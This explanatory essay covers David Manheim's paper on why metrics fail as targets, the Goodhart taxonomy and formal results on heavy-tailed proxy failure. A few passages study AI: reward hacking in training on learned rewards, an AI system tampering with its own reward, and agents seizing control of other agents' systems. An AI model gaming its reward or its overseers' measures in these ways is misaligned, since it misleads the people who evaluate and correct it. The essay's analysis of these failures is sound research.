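# David Manheim's "Building Less-Flawed Metrics": how measures fail as targets and how to design better ones

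## What the paper says about why metrics fail and how to design them

David Manheim's *Building less-flawed metrics* is about the numbers people use to judge and reward one another, such as test scores, sales figures and citation counts. It explains why these numbers so often damage the purpose behind them and how to design ones that do less damage. Manheim, who works at the Technion in Haifa and at the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, published it on 13 October 2023 in *Patterns*, a data science journal. It is a perspective, a format for argument, and contains no new data. Many of its examples are hypothetical.

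The article was five years in the making. Manheim finished a first draft, *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2018), in November 2018 and deposited it in an online archive of economics papers the following month. That draft listed three causes of metric failure. In a January 2020 revision, Manheim listed four and included a six-step design process that remains in the published article. In the 2020 acknowledgments, Manheim credits much of the thinking about human systems to work on metrics for AI in systems of several agents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, had prompted that work, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative had funded it.

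A measure is any number that describes the state of a system, such as how many questions a student asks in a week. It becomes a metric once someone uses it to make decisions or give rewards. The goal is what the metric's designer wants to achieve. Designers who cannot observe their goal directly use a proxy, a measure that stands in for it. Gaming means raising a metric in ways that do not serve the goal, whether or not they break a rule.

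### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, coined his law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. His own account appears in the blog post *goodharts law* (2018). Economists could have expected the oil shock and inflation of 1973–74 to weaken some of their predictive relationships, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdowns seemed worst for the quantities that central banks had chosen as monetary targets. From this he drew his law that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line". In an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*, he says it has made him better known than hundreds of more serious articles.

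Donald Campbell, an American social scientist who studied how to evaluate government programs, came to a similar view by looking at how people behave. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a social indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it monitors. One of his examples was the clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that a police department solves. Some departments under pressure to raise it failed to record complaints, or recorded them only after solving them. Burglars could get lighter sentences by confessing to other burglaries, and the researcher Campbell relied on thought many of these confessions were false.

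Manheim thinks Campbell's law came first, and treats the two laws as related but distinct. Goodhart's law concerns inference, since a relationship that held under old rules may not support predictions under new ones, even if nobody cheats. Robert Lucas soon made the general point famous in economics as the Lucas critique. Campbell's law concerns people who learn to exploit the indicator. The article quotes Keith Hoskin's paraphrase, that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Earlier drafts used the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known wording from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Both versions are more absolute than what Goodhart and Campbell wrote. Goodhart described a tendency and Campbell described growing pressure, which leaves open the possibility that some metrics hold up better than others, and Manheim's design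 advice depends on that possibility.

### Four causes of failure

Manheim groups metric failures under four causes. These overlap with, but are not the same as, the four formal mechanisms that he and Scott Garrabrant described in 2018 as variants of Goodhart's law.

A metric can be flawed before anyone reacts to it, because unsuitable data are easier to find than suitable data. For example, nutrition researchers often ask people what they eat. Self-reports are cheap, but they are inaccurate and easy to falsify. Manheim suggests more direct measurements, such as measuring actual food intake or testing for micronutrients in the body. I think another nutrition example, in the 2020 draft, better shows the problem with choosing a metric for convenience. Total fat intake is easy to measure and explain, but it combines trans fats, which are harmful, with polyunsaturated fats, which seem to be beneficial.

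Better data would not fix a metric that correlates imperfectly with its goal. Taller people are better at basketball on average, but among the very tallest people, the best players are unlikely to be the tallest. Coordination and training matter more once every candidate is tall, so a scout who selects on height alone will miss better players. Manheim suggests combining several imperfect measures. In the 2020 draft, Manheim used a weighted sum of height, athleticism, mastery of skills and experience for basketball, but noted that this is only a partial solution unless someone works out what causes basketball ability.

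A proxy can also be two steps removed from the goal. A team that picks athletes by their 100-meter times is measuring athleticism, which is only loosely tied to success in its sport. Manheim describes the mistake as forgetting that correlation is "not commutative", but this is a slip for "transitive", the word used in the 2018 draft. Correlation is commutative, since height correlates with skill exactly as much as skill correlates with height. It is not transitive, because A can correlate with B, and B with C, while A and C are unrelated or even negatively correlated. In Manheim's example of this, height and coordination both correlate with basketball skill, but very tall people tend to be less coordinated than moderately tall ones. The study he cites for that last claim tested college students in a dancesport program, so it is weak evidence about basketball players.

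A chain of proxies can guarantee little, even when each proxy correlates with the next. If A and B correlate at 0.6, and so do B and C, the correlation between A and C can lie anywhere from −0.28 to 1. It is guaranteed to be positive only when the squares of the two known correlations add up to more than 1, which for two equal correlations means both exceed about 0.71.

Misusing a correlation as an incentive does a different kind of harm, because the reward changes the behavior that produced the correlation. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, so the teacher bases part of the grade on the number of questions each student asks in class. Students now have a reason to ask questions even when they are neither confused nor curious. Some of those questions will waste class time, so the metric stops indicating learning and also hinders it. In the 2018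 draft, the teacher graded students on how close to the front they sat. The later example tests a designer's judgment better, because asking questions plausibly does help students learn, at least when they want the answers. Manheim recommends working out how the measured quantity affects the goal and making manipulation harder, for example through secrecy or randomization.

Finally, the goal itself may be unknown, incoherent or in conflict with other goals. Manheim's main example is education, whose aims may include future academic contribution, life satisfaction, fitness for the job market, intellectual curiosity and informed citizenship. These aims are hard to measure and often conflict, and the people who set priorities seldom discuss them. Grade averages and completion rates serve as substitutes, although they correlate poorly with long-term outcomes. Refining the statistics doesn't help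 when committee members want incompatible things. Manheim recommends structured discussion and a willingness to satisfice, Herbert Simon's term for settling on an acceptable solution instead of the best one. He also argues that an incoherent metric is often worse than no metric, but gives no evidence comparing the two.

Manheim's section on solutions contains a second slip. He reordered the causes for the published article but left the solutions in the order of the 2020 draft, so the numbering of the two lists no longer matches.

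| Cause of failure | Place in the diagnosis | Place among the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable data are hard to find | 1 | 3 |
| Correlation is imperfect | 2 | 1 |
| Correlations are misused as incentives | 3 | 2 |
| The goal is unknown or incoherent | 4 | 4 |

The discussion of solutions also opens with a "first example" about conference attendance as a proxy for academic contribution, but no such example appears earlier in the paper. The conference example replaced the basketball sum in the 2020 draft.

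### What to want from a metric, and how to think about it

Manheim next sets out seven desiderata, the properties a designer should weigh:

- Cost: what it takes to collect the data.
- Availability: whether the data already exist, and how far they lag behind events.
- Immediacy: whether feedback arrives soon enough to be of use. A year-end bonus may motivate people less than a prompt reward.
- Simplicity: whether participants understand the metric well enough to respond to it. The same understanding helps them manipulate it.
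- Fairness: whether the metric is in proportion to the actual goals, whether it favors some groups, and whether it pushes costs onto other parts of the system.
- Trust: whether administrators and participants trust each other not to manipulate the metric, and whether each side could tell if the other did.
- Non-corruptibility: who is able to alter the data, and whether cheating pays. Manheim counts administrators among the possible cheats.

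The definitions and the design process list seven desiderata, though one sentence in the article counts six because it folds immediacy into availability. No metric does well on all of them, and the right weights depend on the setting. Public authorities face a heavier burden on fairness and non-corruptibility, while private firms more often need immediacy. Resistance to gaming may matter more where participation is compulsory or the rewards are large. Manheim also includes a table that uses plus and minus signs to show how each design choice affects each desideratum. The signs are based on his judgment rather than on measurements.

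The five design considerations are ways of thinking about a metric before it goes into use. Coherence means deciding what the metric is for. Otherwise, people tend to measure whatever is easy to count, such as lines of code instead of how well the code performs, and managers start to treat the measure as the goal, an error that accounting researchers call strategy surrogation. Causal forethought means asking whether raising the measure would help achieve the goal. For example, a school that rewards attendance may fill its classrooms with students who sleep or disrupt the lesson. Manheim recommends writing down a theory of change, an explicit account of how an action leads to the result.

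Structured discussion and compromise is for cases where the people involved want different things. It takes a lot of time and analysis, and Manheim considers it a poor fit for many small problems.

Pre-gaming means imagining, before launch, how people would game the metric, and then changing the metric or attaching conditions to the reward. It borrows from the pre-mortem, an exercise popularized by the psychologist Gary Klein in which a team supposes that its project has failed and asks why. Manheim warns that people often run these exercises badly. He also warns against adding a rule for every loophole. If a school counts teachers' classroom hours, teachers may cut back on lesson planning and on consulting colleagues. If the school then mandates each of those activities, teachers can no longer choose what helps most in their own case.

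Designers monitor behavior because they expect even a good metric to go wrong as people adapt to it. They set dates for review and watch other measures that would reveal the damage. Overly aggressive selling, for instance, should show up as fewer repeat sales or less satisfied customers. The amount of all this work that is justified depends on the stakes. Manheim accepts that sometimes the risks are minor and the easy metric is good enough, provided someone has chosen it deliberately.

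### The six steps, applied to a grade for asking questions

Manheim gathers this advice into a six-step process, but he calls the outline far from complete. He reports no case of anyone following it and doesn't apply it to his own examples. His example of the teacher who wants to grade students on questions is convenient for trying the process, because the teacher's plan is simple and its flaw is already known.

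The design process begins with understanding the system's scope, its causal structure, and the people it affects. The teacher has seen that students who ask questions learn more, which has at least two possible explanations. Curious, well-prepared students may both ask more and learn more, in which case rewarding questions gains nothing. Or asking may clear up confusion, in which case it helps only students who are confused and want an answer. Even without a study, the teacher can see that neither explanation supports rewarding the number of questions. The people affected also include shy students, classmates who lose lesson time, and anyone who later reads the grade as a sign of what the student knows.

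That last group matters when the teacher identifies goals. The immediate goal is for students to learn the material, and a broader one might be for them to feel free to admit confusion. But a grade is also meant to show what a student has learned, and points for talking make it a less accurate measure of that. The teacher therefore has a reason to encourage questions without using the grade, or at least to give participation a separate mark.

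The next step is to check the tally of questions against the desiderata. The tally takes little effort, and it is available, immediate and simple. It does badly on fairness, because it favors confident students and those the teacher calls on. It does worse on non-corruptibility, since any student can produce a question at will. It also weakens trust, because the person who keeps the tally decides who gets to speak. These weaknesses matter most in a compulsory, graded class, and the tally's strengths are mostly conveniences, so the teacher might accept a measure that takes more work.

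Brainstorming measures is the fourth step, which is later than usual. The teacher in the example started here and stopped at the first idea. Other candidates are a two-minute quiz at the end of the lesson, a written question from every student, or the teacher's own judgment of whether a question moved the discussion along. One of Manheim's prompts is to ask what the measures fail to capture. All of these measures except the quiz miss the student who learns by listening to other people's questions.

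Pre-gaming belongs to the fifth step, to consider and plan. Under the original scheme, students would split one question into three, ask things they already know, or save up questions for the days when the teacher is counting. Requiring a written question from every student removes the competition for airtime but still encourages filler. In this step the designer also decides whether to use a measure for reward or for diagnosis, and this decision probably changes the teacher's scheme the most. Students have no reason to inflate an ungraded tally, and it can still show who has gone quiet or which topic caused the most confusion. Manheim similarly suggests that a firm could use performance measures to pair strong employees with struggling ones instead of to set bonuses. The teacher could then use the quiz for whatever grading is needed.

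Last, the teacher sets a date to review the arrangement and decides what would trigger an earlier review. Four weeks would be a reasonable first interval. One trigger might be that students ask more questions while quiz results stay flat, and another that the class falls behind schedule. If the teacher had gone ahead with the original plan, either sign would have revealed the problem within about a month, before the plan affected a whole year's grades.

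## Formal models of how a proxy comes apart from its goal

The four causes in Manheim's article have a more mathematical predecessor. In the 2017 blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that proxies fail when optimized in at least four ways: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) then gave each variant a simple formula or causal diagram and divided some into subtypes.

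The model starts from a system with a set of possible states, s. A regulator, meaning whoever controls the metric, wants states with a high value of a goal, G(s). The regulator can't act on G(s) directly, so it sets a threshold c for a metric, M(s), and admits only states where M(s) ≥ c. For a university, the states might be applicants, G(s) how much each would learn, and M(s) each applicant's entrance exam score. Raising c increases the selection pressure. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimization makes the statistical relationship between M and G collapse.

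### Regressional: selecting for luck

In the regressional variant, M = G + noise, where M is the metric, G is the goal, and the noise is normally distributed. A state with a high M probably has a high G, but it probably also has positive noise, so its G tends to be lower than its M.

The effect is easy to calculate when G and the noise are independent and both standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1). M then has a standard deviation of √2. The top 1% of a normal distribution lies on average about 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the top 1% of states by M have a mean M of about 3.77. G and the noise contribute equally to M, so mean G is half of that, about 1.88. A regulator who could select on G would get about 2.67. Selecting on M therefore loses about 30% of the possible gain, but it still does much better than choosing at random, which would give a mean G of 0.

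A second proxy helps if its noise is independent of the first proxy's. Averaging the two proxies then cuts the variance of the noise in half and raises mean G to about 2.18. If the proxies share the same noise, averaging them gains nothing. If their noises correlate at 0.5, mean G is about 2.01, and more than half of the gain is lost. A university gains little from adding a second exam if the same coaching raises scores on both.

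Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable for any inexact metric. But Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that a regulator who knows the distribution of the noise can sometimes remove most of it. In their example, G is standard normal and the noise is either +10 or −10, with equal probability. A reading of 11.5 then almost certainly means that G is 1.5, and a reading of −8 that G is 2. A regulator who estimates G from each reading would therefore choose the second state, which is better, instead of the one with the higher reading.

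### Extremal: leaving the familiar range

Extremal Goodhart can happen without any noise. Selection pushes the system into states unlike those in which the regulator observed the relationship between M and G.

One subtype is model insufficiency, with the formula M = G(s) + G′(s). The second term is best read as the error of a simplified model, which is small in the range the modeler studied and larger outside it. For example, a straight line can fit a short stretch of a curve well but fit poorly further along. The other subtype is a change of regime, where the relationship between M and G changes at some value a, with G = M + x up to that point and G = M + y beyond it. For example, wind speed depends on height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, so even a perfect model of the lower air fails higher up.

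*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a geometric example in which the metric M and the goal G correlate positively, but only states inside a large circle around the origin are possible. At first, choosing a higher M also brings a higher G. With enough selection, the regulator reaches the edge of the circle, where the point with the highest M has a G of 0, no better than the average state.

### Causal: changing the system

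So far the regulator has only chosen among states. Causal Goodhart arises when the regulator intervenes to change them. Manheim and Garrabrant draw three diagrams:

- Shared cause: X affects both the goal and the metric, and the regulator pushes X to its maximum. Both may improve, but X no longer varies, so it no longer makes them move together. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, scores on two different tests will probably correlate less than before.
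- Intermediary: the goal affects X, and X affects the metric. Once the regulator fixes X, the metric carries no information about the goal.
- Metric manipulation: the regulator sets the metric directly, like a teacher who changes the grades.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a test for this variant. The failure goes away if the regulator picks states with a high M instead of producing a high M. A teacher looking for strong students could reasonably pick those who ask many questions, even if making other students ask more would teach them nothing. A regulator who misunderstands the causes but only selects can still do badly, though through a different variant. For instance, overlooking a second cause of the metric adds noise, which worsens the regressional effect. In machine learning, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi find in *On the strength of goodhart's law* that ignoring causal structure during learning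 leads to misalignment between proxy and goal.

### Adversarial: other people's goals

The adversarial variant adds an agent whose goal, H, differs from the regulator's. In the subtype named after Campbell's law, the regulator's metric is again M = G + X, where X is noise. The agent knows this and acts first, favoring states where H × X is high, so that H and X are either both strongly positive or both strongly negative. The regulator then selects for high M, which removes most of the states with negative X. Most of the remaining states have high H, which is what the agent wanted.

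The top-1% example shows how strong this can be. Let H be another independent standard normal. Across all states, H and H × X have a correlation of 0. Among the 1% that the regulator selects, it is about 0.93. (Manheim and Garrabrant state the zero correlation for noise with any mean, but it holds only when the mean is 0.)

In a cobra effect, a regulator gives an agent an incentive to improve a metric, which is formally modeled as adding the metric to the agent's original goal. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In a normal cobra effect, the agent exploits a cause of the metric that the regulator overlooked, such as breeding. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent raises the metric only by selection, as when a school with a bonus for exam results admits children who already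 test well.

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) extends the variants of Goodhart's law to several interacting agents. Its five failure modes are accidental steering, coordination failure, adversarial optimization, feeding another agent false or filtered data, and taking control of the system that agent runs on. The first two can occur without hostility. For example, fishing fleets in separate regions can each take a catch that looks safe locally and together cause the fish population to collapse.

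### How the variants relate to the four causes

Manheim's 2023 article cites the 2018 paper but deliberately classifies the failures rather than the mathematics. The causes of failure are mostly mistakes or difficulties in designing a metric, and the 2018 paper's variants describe what happens once someone optimizes it, so one cause can lead to several variants.

| Cause in the 2023 article | Corresponding variants |
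|---|---|
| Suitable data are hard to find | None of its own, though poor data can worsen any of them |
| Correlation is imperfect | Regressional, and extremal at high values |
| Correlations are misused as incentives | Causal and adversarial, and extremal if the designer extrapolates |
| The goal is unknown or incoherent | Outside the model |

A lack of suitable data can fall under more than one variant. When people report their own diets, for example, forgetting what they ate adds noise, which is a regressional problem, while lying because a reward depends on their answers creates an adversarial one.

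An incoherent goal fits the 2018 model even less well, because the model needs a function G(s) that assigns one number to each state. A committee whose members want incompatible things may have no such function, in which case M has nothing to diverge from. Manheim acknowledges that the first three causes assume a coherent goal, and thinks Goodhart and Campbell assumed one too. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that even one person rarely has a coherent utility function, citing experiments in which people's choices systematically break the consistency rules it requires. The results that follow all take G as given, so they can't help a designer who hasn't decided what the goal is.

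### When more selection does harm

The 2018 regressional formula assumes normal noise, so a stricter threshold always raises the expected value of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, keep the equation but allow other distributions. They write M = G + ξ, where ξ is the gap between metric and goal, and select the top fraction α of states by M. They then track the correlation between M and G within the selected group as α shrinks toward 0. They call it weak Goodhart if the correlation is near zero, which makes further selection useless, and strong Goodhart if it is negative, which makes further selection harmful. In infinite Goodhart, the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

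The outcome depends mainly on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. Tails are light for human heights and heavy for incomes. While G and ξ are independent, the main results are:

- If the goal is bounded and the gap is exponential, the correlation reaches exactly zero and the expected goal levels off.
- If both are normal, the correlation shrinks toward zero. In the top-1% example, it drops from 0.71 across all states to about 0.30 among those selected. The goal still benefits, since tightening the selection to the top 0.1% raises mean G from 1.88 to 2.38.
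- If the goal is bounded and the gap follows a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution, the correlation turns negative. The expected goal rises at first, then falls back to its level without any selection.
- If both follow power laws, the metric works very well when the goal has the heavier tail. When the gap has the heavier tail, strong selection is harmful.

An earlier blog post by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), gives the intuition. A normally distributed value that is at least 4 standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1% chance of being at least 5 above it. With tails this light, a high M usually comes from a fairly high G and a fairly high gap ξ. With heavy tails, one enormous value is more likely than two large ones, and if ξ has the heavier tail, the enormous value is nearly always ξ.

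The correlation is negative because power-law values tend to overshoot a threshold by more when the threshold is higher. States with a low G need a larger gap to be admitted, so they tend to overshoot by more. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the average M of admitted states with goal value g is m + (m − g)/(β − 2), where m is the threshold and a larger β means a lighter tail. With m = 10 and β = 5, admitted states average 13.3 on the metric if G = 0 and 13 if G = 1, so the metric ranks the worse states higher on average.

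They also offer a rough rule for heavy-tailed gaps. If the overall correlation is ρ, trouble may start once the selected fraction α is smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1). Even with a correlation of 0.9, selecting much less than half of the candidates would be risky, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is too pessimistic in some cases. In their example with two power laws, harm began only when about one in four million candidates was selected, whereas under the rule it would have begun near one in 256.

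*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* notes that as long as the gap is independent of the goal, even extreme selection does no worse on average than picking at random. Such selection is "harmful" only in that the regulator loses the gains from moderate selection. To get infinite Goodhart, El-Mhamdi and Hoang had to drop independence and give the gap heavier tails in worse states. They also simulated 100,000 recommendation algorithms for a user whose tastes drift toward whatever they have already seen, using a metric that underestimated this drift. The metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8, but the algorithm with the best metric score, about 61,000, scored only 986 on the goal, while the best goal score available was about 56,500.

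### Dropping independence

Independence is a strong assumption, because complicated plans, for example, may have larger effects and also be harder to judge. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, do without it. They also define the outcomes mainly by what happens to the expected goal as the threshold rises:

- No Goodhart: M and G stay positively correlated, and the expected goal approaches its maximum.
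- Benign: the correlation goes to zero, but the expected goal still approaches its maximum.
- Weak: the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- Strong: the expected goal approaches its minimum.

The 2025 labels do not match the 2024 ones. The top-1% example is weak Goodhart under the 2024 definitions but benign under the 2025 ones. The case of a bounded goal with an independent power-law gap changes from strong to weak, because the goal's expected value falls only back to its starting level.

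Their main positive result is that the outcome is benign when the goal and the gap are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance, whatever their correlation. For a high threshold m, the expected goal is about m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the gap and c is their covariance. Setting a = b = 1 and c = 0 gives m/2, half the threshold, as in the worked example.

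Majka and El-Mhamdi summarize this as showing that dependence doesn't change the effect when both tails are light, but they prove something narrower. Suppose G is standard normal, and the metric is exact except when G is between −1 and 1, where it has normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Both tails are light, but very high metric values come far more often from mediocre states with large positive noise than from exceptional states. As the threshold rises, mean G levels off at 1. If the same noise applied to every state, mean G would keep rising, so making the metric more accurate for the best states makes hard selection less useful.

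Their second case has an exponentially distributed goal and a heavy-tailed gap that tends to be large where the goal is small. As the threshold rises, the expected goal falls to 0, its minimum, and it falls faster when the gap's tail is lighter. Doubling a high threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter when the tail exponent is 3, and to a sixteenth when it is 5. This is one constructed example, but it shows that a designer can't judge the danger from the tail's thickness alone.

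A designer would also struggle to learn the tails in advance, because measuring the gap between proxy and goal requires measuring the goal. Maier and colleagues conclude that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI and that developers need a limit on optimization. The first conclusion is a judgment, because their theorems cover only particular families of distributions. The idea that moderate optimization can help where extreme optimization hurts has more formal support. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an enormous amount of information about the true goal. If the agent's capabilities are sufficiently constrained, some proxies still lead to better results than the status quo.

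The method of optimization also matters. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied AI training on a learned reward, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. If the reward's error is heavy-tailed, some resulting models can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reports that choosing the best of a limited number of sampled answers avoids the severe form of this problem. Its guarantee covers some heavy tails but not power laws.

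### Objections to the taxonomy

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional variant isn't Goodhart's law. If taller people are better at basketball on average at every height, then height was an imperfect guide to ability before anyone selected on it and remains one afterward, so the relationship between the two hasn't collapsed.

This is basically right for normal noise. In the worked example, each extra unit of M brings half a unit of G, however strict the threshold. The correlation falls among the selected states because they differ less in M. But the same equation with a power-law gap produces a collapse, and a designer who sees only moderate values may not know which case applies. That seems a good reason to keep the regressional variant, though its definition shouldn't be restricted to normal noise. Demski and Garrabrant also give a practical reason. They expect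 the regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial variants to appear in roughly that order as optimization gets stronger, so fixing the first is little evidence that the rest are fixed.

The other main complaint is that "adversarial" is too broad. It could cover both an executive who inflates reported earnings and an AI system that tampers with its own reward. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* still accepts it as a useful category that needs dividing further. Manheim replied in a comment below the post that the 2018 paper had already described this variant as less clear than the others, and he pointed to the work on several agents. The category is worth keeping because it calls for different remedies. For example, averaging two independent proxies reduces noise but does little against someone who can game both.

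*Goodhart Taxonomy* goes further and treats adversarial behavior as the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. That describes Campbell's law better than Goodhart's, by the distinction Manheim later drew. Manheim and Garrabrant are more careful. They link the adversarial variant most closely to Campbell and note that their categories don't match what either Goodhart or Campbell originally discussed.

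## The recommended metric features, compared with metrics in real use

Once a designer has thought a metric through, Manheim lists nine options for the metric itself, which he calls metric features. One of them, secrecy, has been tried on a large scale in England, where in 2014 the government began hiding the pass mark for a reading test taken by six-year-olds.

### More data and more measures

New data sources can reveal things that existing metrics miss. Hospital administrative records are sometimes as useful as clinical data for understanding risk, and a website's logs can reveal problems without a user survey. Novelty also protects a measure for a while because nobody has learned to game it, but nobody knows how it fails yet either. Publishing the data lets outsiders check the metric, but it also makes manipulation easier.

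The h-index, which the physicist J. E. Hirsch proposed in 2005, is another of Manheim's examples of a metric chosen because its data were easy to find. A scientist's h-index is the largest number h for which h of their papers have at least h citations each. Anyone with a citation database can compute it quickly. But a scientist with two papers cited 5,000 times each scores 2, while one with ten papers cited ten times each scores 10. Universities use the index in tenure decisions and funders use it for grants, but Hirsch did not discuss how researchers might respond to it. It can be easy to game, since a few self-citations to the right papers are enough to raise the score. Manheim also objects that "scientific output" is too vague a goal for any single number. He gives no figures on whether the h-index has become a worse guide to quality since universities adopted it.

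Diversification means using several measures, so that people have less reason to neglect whatever a single measure leaves out. If a school's rating depends half on reading and half on arithmetic, science, art and physical education count for nothing. Even a crude measure of time spent on art would give the school some reason to keep teaching it. But each new measure makes the system harder to understand, and the designer has to work out how people might game that measure. Extra measures also add little if one trick works on all of them, as with the two exams that share the same coaching. Testing more subjects also takes more class time.

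Aggregation combines several measures into one score. This makes comparison easier and can help a committee whose members disagree about what matters, because each member's preferred measure gets some weight. It can also make gaming harder if the measures reward different behavior. But a single score can hide important differences. Suppose 77% of pupils pass at School A and 70% at School B. At School A, 90% of pupils come from well-off families, and the pass rate is 80% for them and 50% for poorer pupils. School B has equal numbers of well-off and poorer pupils, with pass rates of 85% and 55% respectively. School B does better with both groups but looks worse overall, an example of Simpson's paradox. Reporting each group separately avoids the problem.

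### Hiding or delaying the details

A secret metric is meant to leave people with nothing to pursue except the goal. Exams work this way, since students know the subject but not the questions. Secrecy therefore works only if people understand the goal and can't easily guess the metric. Manheim warns that secrecy tends to wear off as people work out what earned their rewards. It can also fail if the officials who run the metric are themselves judged on the results. He thinks secret metrics work best when the designer uses them once and then changes them.

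With post hoc specification, the designer chooses the metric, or its weights, after people have acted, and can then ignore or penalize any measure that people have gamed. Choosing afterward risks favoritism, because the designer already knows who will benefit. In Manheim's safer version, the designer announces a list of measures in advance and only their weights can change later, ideally set by an uninvolved third party. Feedback still arrives late, which makes it less useful for motivating people.

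Randomization leaves the weights, or the choice of measure, to chance, so gaming one measure brings less reward on average. Assigning different metrics to different groups at random also lets the designer compare how well they work. However, people may find it unfair that luck affects their reward, and random weights will not match the real importance of each task.

Randomly choosing which task determines pay can discourage an employee from neglecting the others. Suppose an employee has 10 hours to divide between tasks A and B, both of which the employer needs, and produces 1.2 units an hour on A but only 1 on B. If pay depends on the average output of the two tasks, the employee earns most by spending all 10 hours on A. If the employer instead tosses a coin after the work is done and pays only for the task it selects, the average weight on each task is the same, but an employee who works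 only on A has a 50% chance of earning nothing. If the employee values pay in proportion to its square root, a standard way to model dislike of risk, the employee does best by spending about 5.5 hours on A and 4.5 on B.

This works only because the employee dislikes risk. Someone who cares only about average pay would still spend every hour on A. The effect is also weaker when the tasks differ strongly. An employee four times as productive on A would spend 8 hours on it even with the same dislike of risk. The employer may also have to offer more pay to make up for the uncertainty. If the employer can afford to measure both tasks, it could instead pay for whichever output is lower, which produces a similar balance without hiding anything.

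Secrecy can also make a metric less accurate. Suppose a college wants to admit every applicant with a true ability of at least 50, and coaching can add up to 5 points to anyone's score. If the college announces a pass mark of 55, everyone with an ability of 50 or more can get in, with coaching if necessary, and nobody else can. The coaching is wasteful, but the college admits the right people. If it hides the mark, an applicant with an ability of 52 may skip coaching and fail. Lowering the hidden mark to 50 would solve that problem, but then someone with an ability of 46 who learned the mark from a friend could get coached and pass. Hiding a metric is therefore riskier when some people can find it out and others can't.

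### Relying less on the number

Soft metrics, such as peer ratings, rely on human judgment. Programmers who rate each other's work can mark down fast but sloppy code that a count of lines would reward. The ratings take time, and people may flatter their raters or try to look busy. If a better rating for one person means a worse one for another, colleagues also have a reason to undermine each other.

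Limiting maximization means setting a standard to reach or capping the reward. A salesperson who gets a fixed bonus for hitting a target has less reason to pressure customers after reaching it. This fits the formal results in which moderate selection helps and extreme selection hurts. But people below the standard may still cheat to reach it, and those above it may stop trying.

A limit can also become a target. Regulators cap how many hours airline crews can be on duty. Manheim, citing the safety specialist Steven Shorrock, says that once airlines had to log these hours, they tried to keep crews as close to the cap as possible. He thinks crews may now be more overworked than before, but gives no figures. Even if average hours rose, the cap could still have made flying safer by ending the longest shifts. Judging the cap would require data on fatigue or accidents as well as hours.

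Manheim's other example is emissions credits, which a country or company can earn by cutting emissions and then sell to others that have missed their own targets. He cites a 2016 study of the Clean Development Mechanism, an international credit scheme, and says the credits were worthless partly because there were too many of them. Suppose a factory is expected to emit 100 tons but would have emitted only 80 without the scheme. If it sells 20 tons of credits and the buyer emits 20 tons more as a result, total emissions rise by 20 tons. Manheim treats this as a problem with fixed targets, since countries that have met theirs have no reason to do more. But measurement is also a problem, because nobody can observe what the factory would have emitted without the scheme. The emissions tax he proposes instead avoids that problem by charging for what the factory actually emits.

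The last feature is abandoning measurement, which makes sense when a metric would cost more or do more harm than its incentives are worth. Manheim cites research on civil servants, including some in Nigeria, that found autonomy more effective than extensive monitoring. He usually prefers to keep measuring but stop attaching rewards, though someone else may attach one later. For example, some American insurers may pay to treat panic disorder but not generalized anxiety disorder, which gives clinicians a reason to change a diagnosis so a patient can afford care.

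### The table of trade-offs

Manheim's table rates his five design considerations and eight of the nine features, omitting new data sources. Its six columns cover every desideratum except trust. Each rating is a plus, a minus, or a hash for mixed effects. Only the row for monitoring behavior has a mark in every column, with minuses for availability, cost and immediacy, a hash for simplicity, and pluses for fairness and non-corruptibility.

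Secret metrics are the only feature without a plus. Their row has two minuses and a hash, which is odd because the article's text says secrecy can be effective at preventing gaming. The table has no column for trust, which makes secrecy, post hoc specification and randomization look better than they should, since with all three, people have to accept a judgment whose details they can't check in advance.

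### England's phonics check

The phonics check tests whether children can turn letters into sounds. Each child reads 40 words aloud to a teacher, who marks each one right or wrong. Half the words are invented, such as "strom", so that children can't rely on memory. Since 2012, state schools in England have given the check to pupils at the end of Year 1, when most are six. Children who fall below the pass mark should get extra help and take it again a year later.

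Manheim uses the check as an example of a diagnostic test that officials turned into a way of grading teachers and schools. He cites a study of 292 six-year-olds by Duff, Mengoni, Bailey and Snowling (2015) for its diagnostic value. Results from a 2011 pilot also suggest that the check was informative. A May 2013 Department for Education research report found that 63% of pupils who met the standard in the pilot went on to read above the expected level at age seven, compared with 14% of those who did not.

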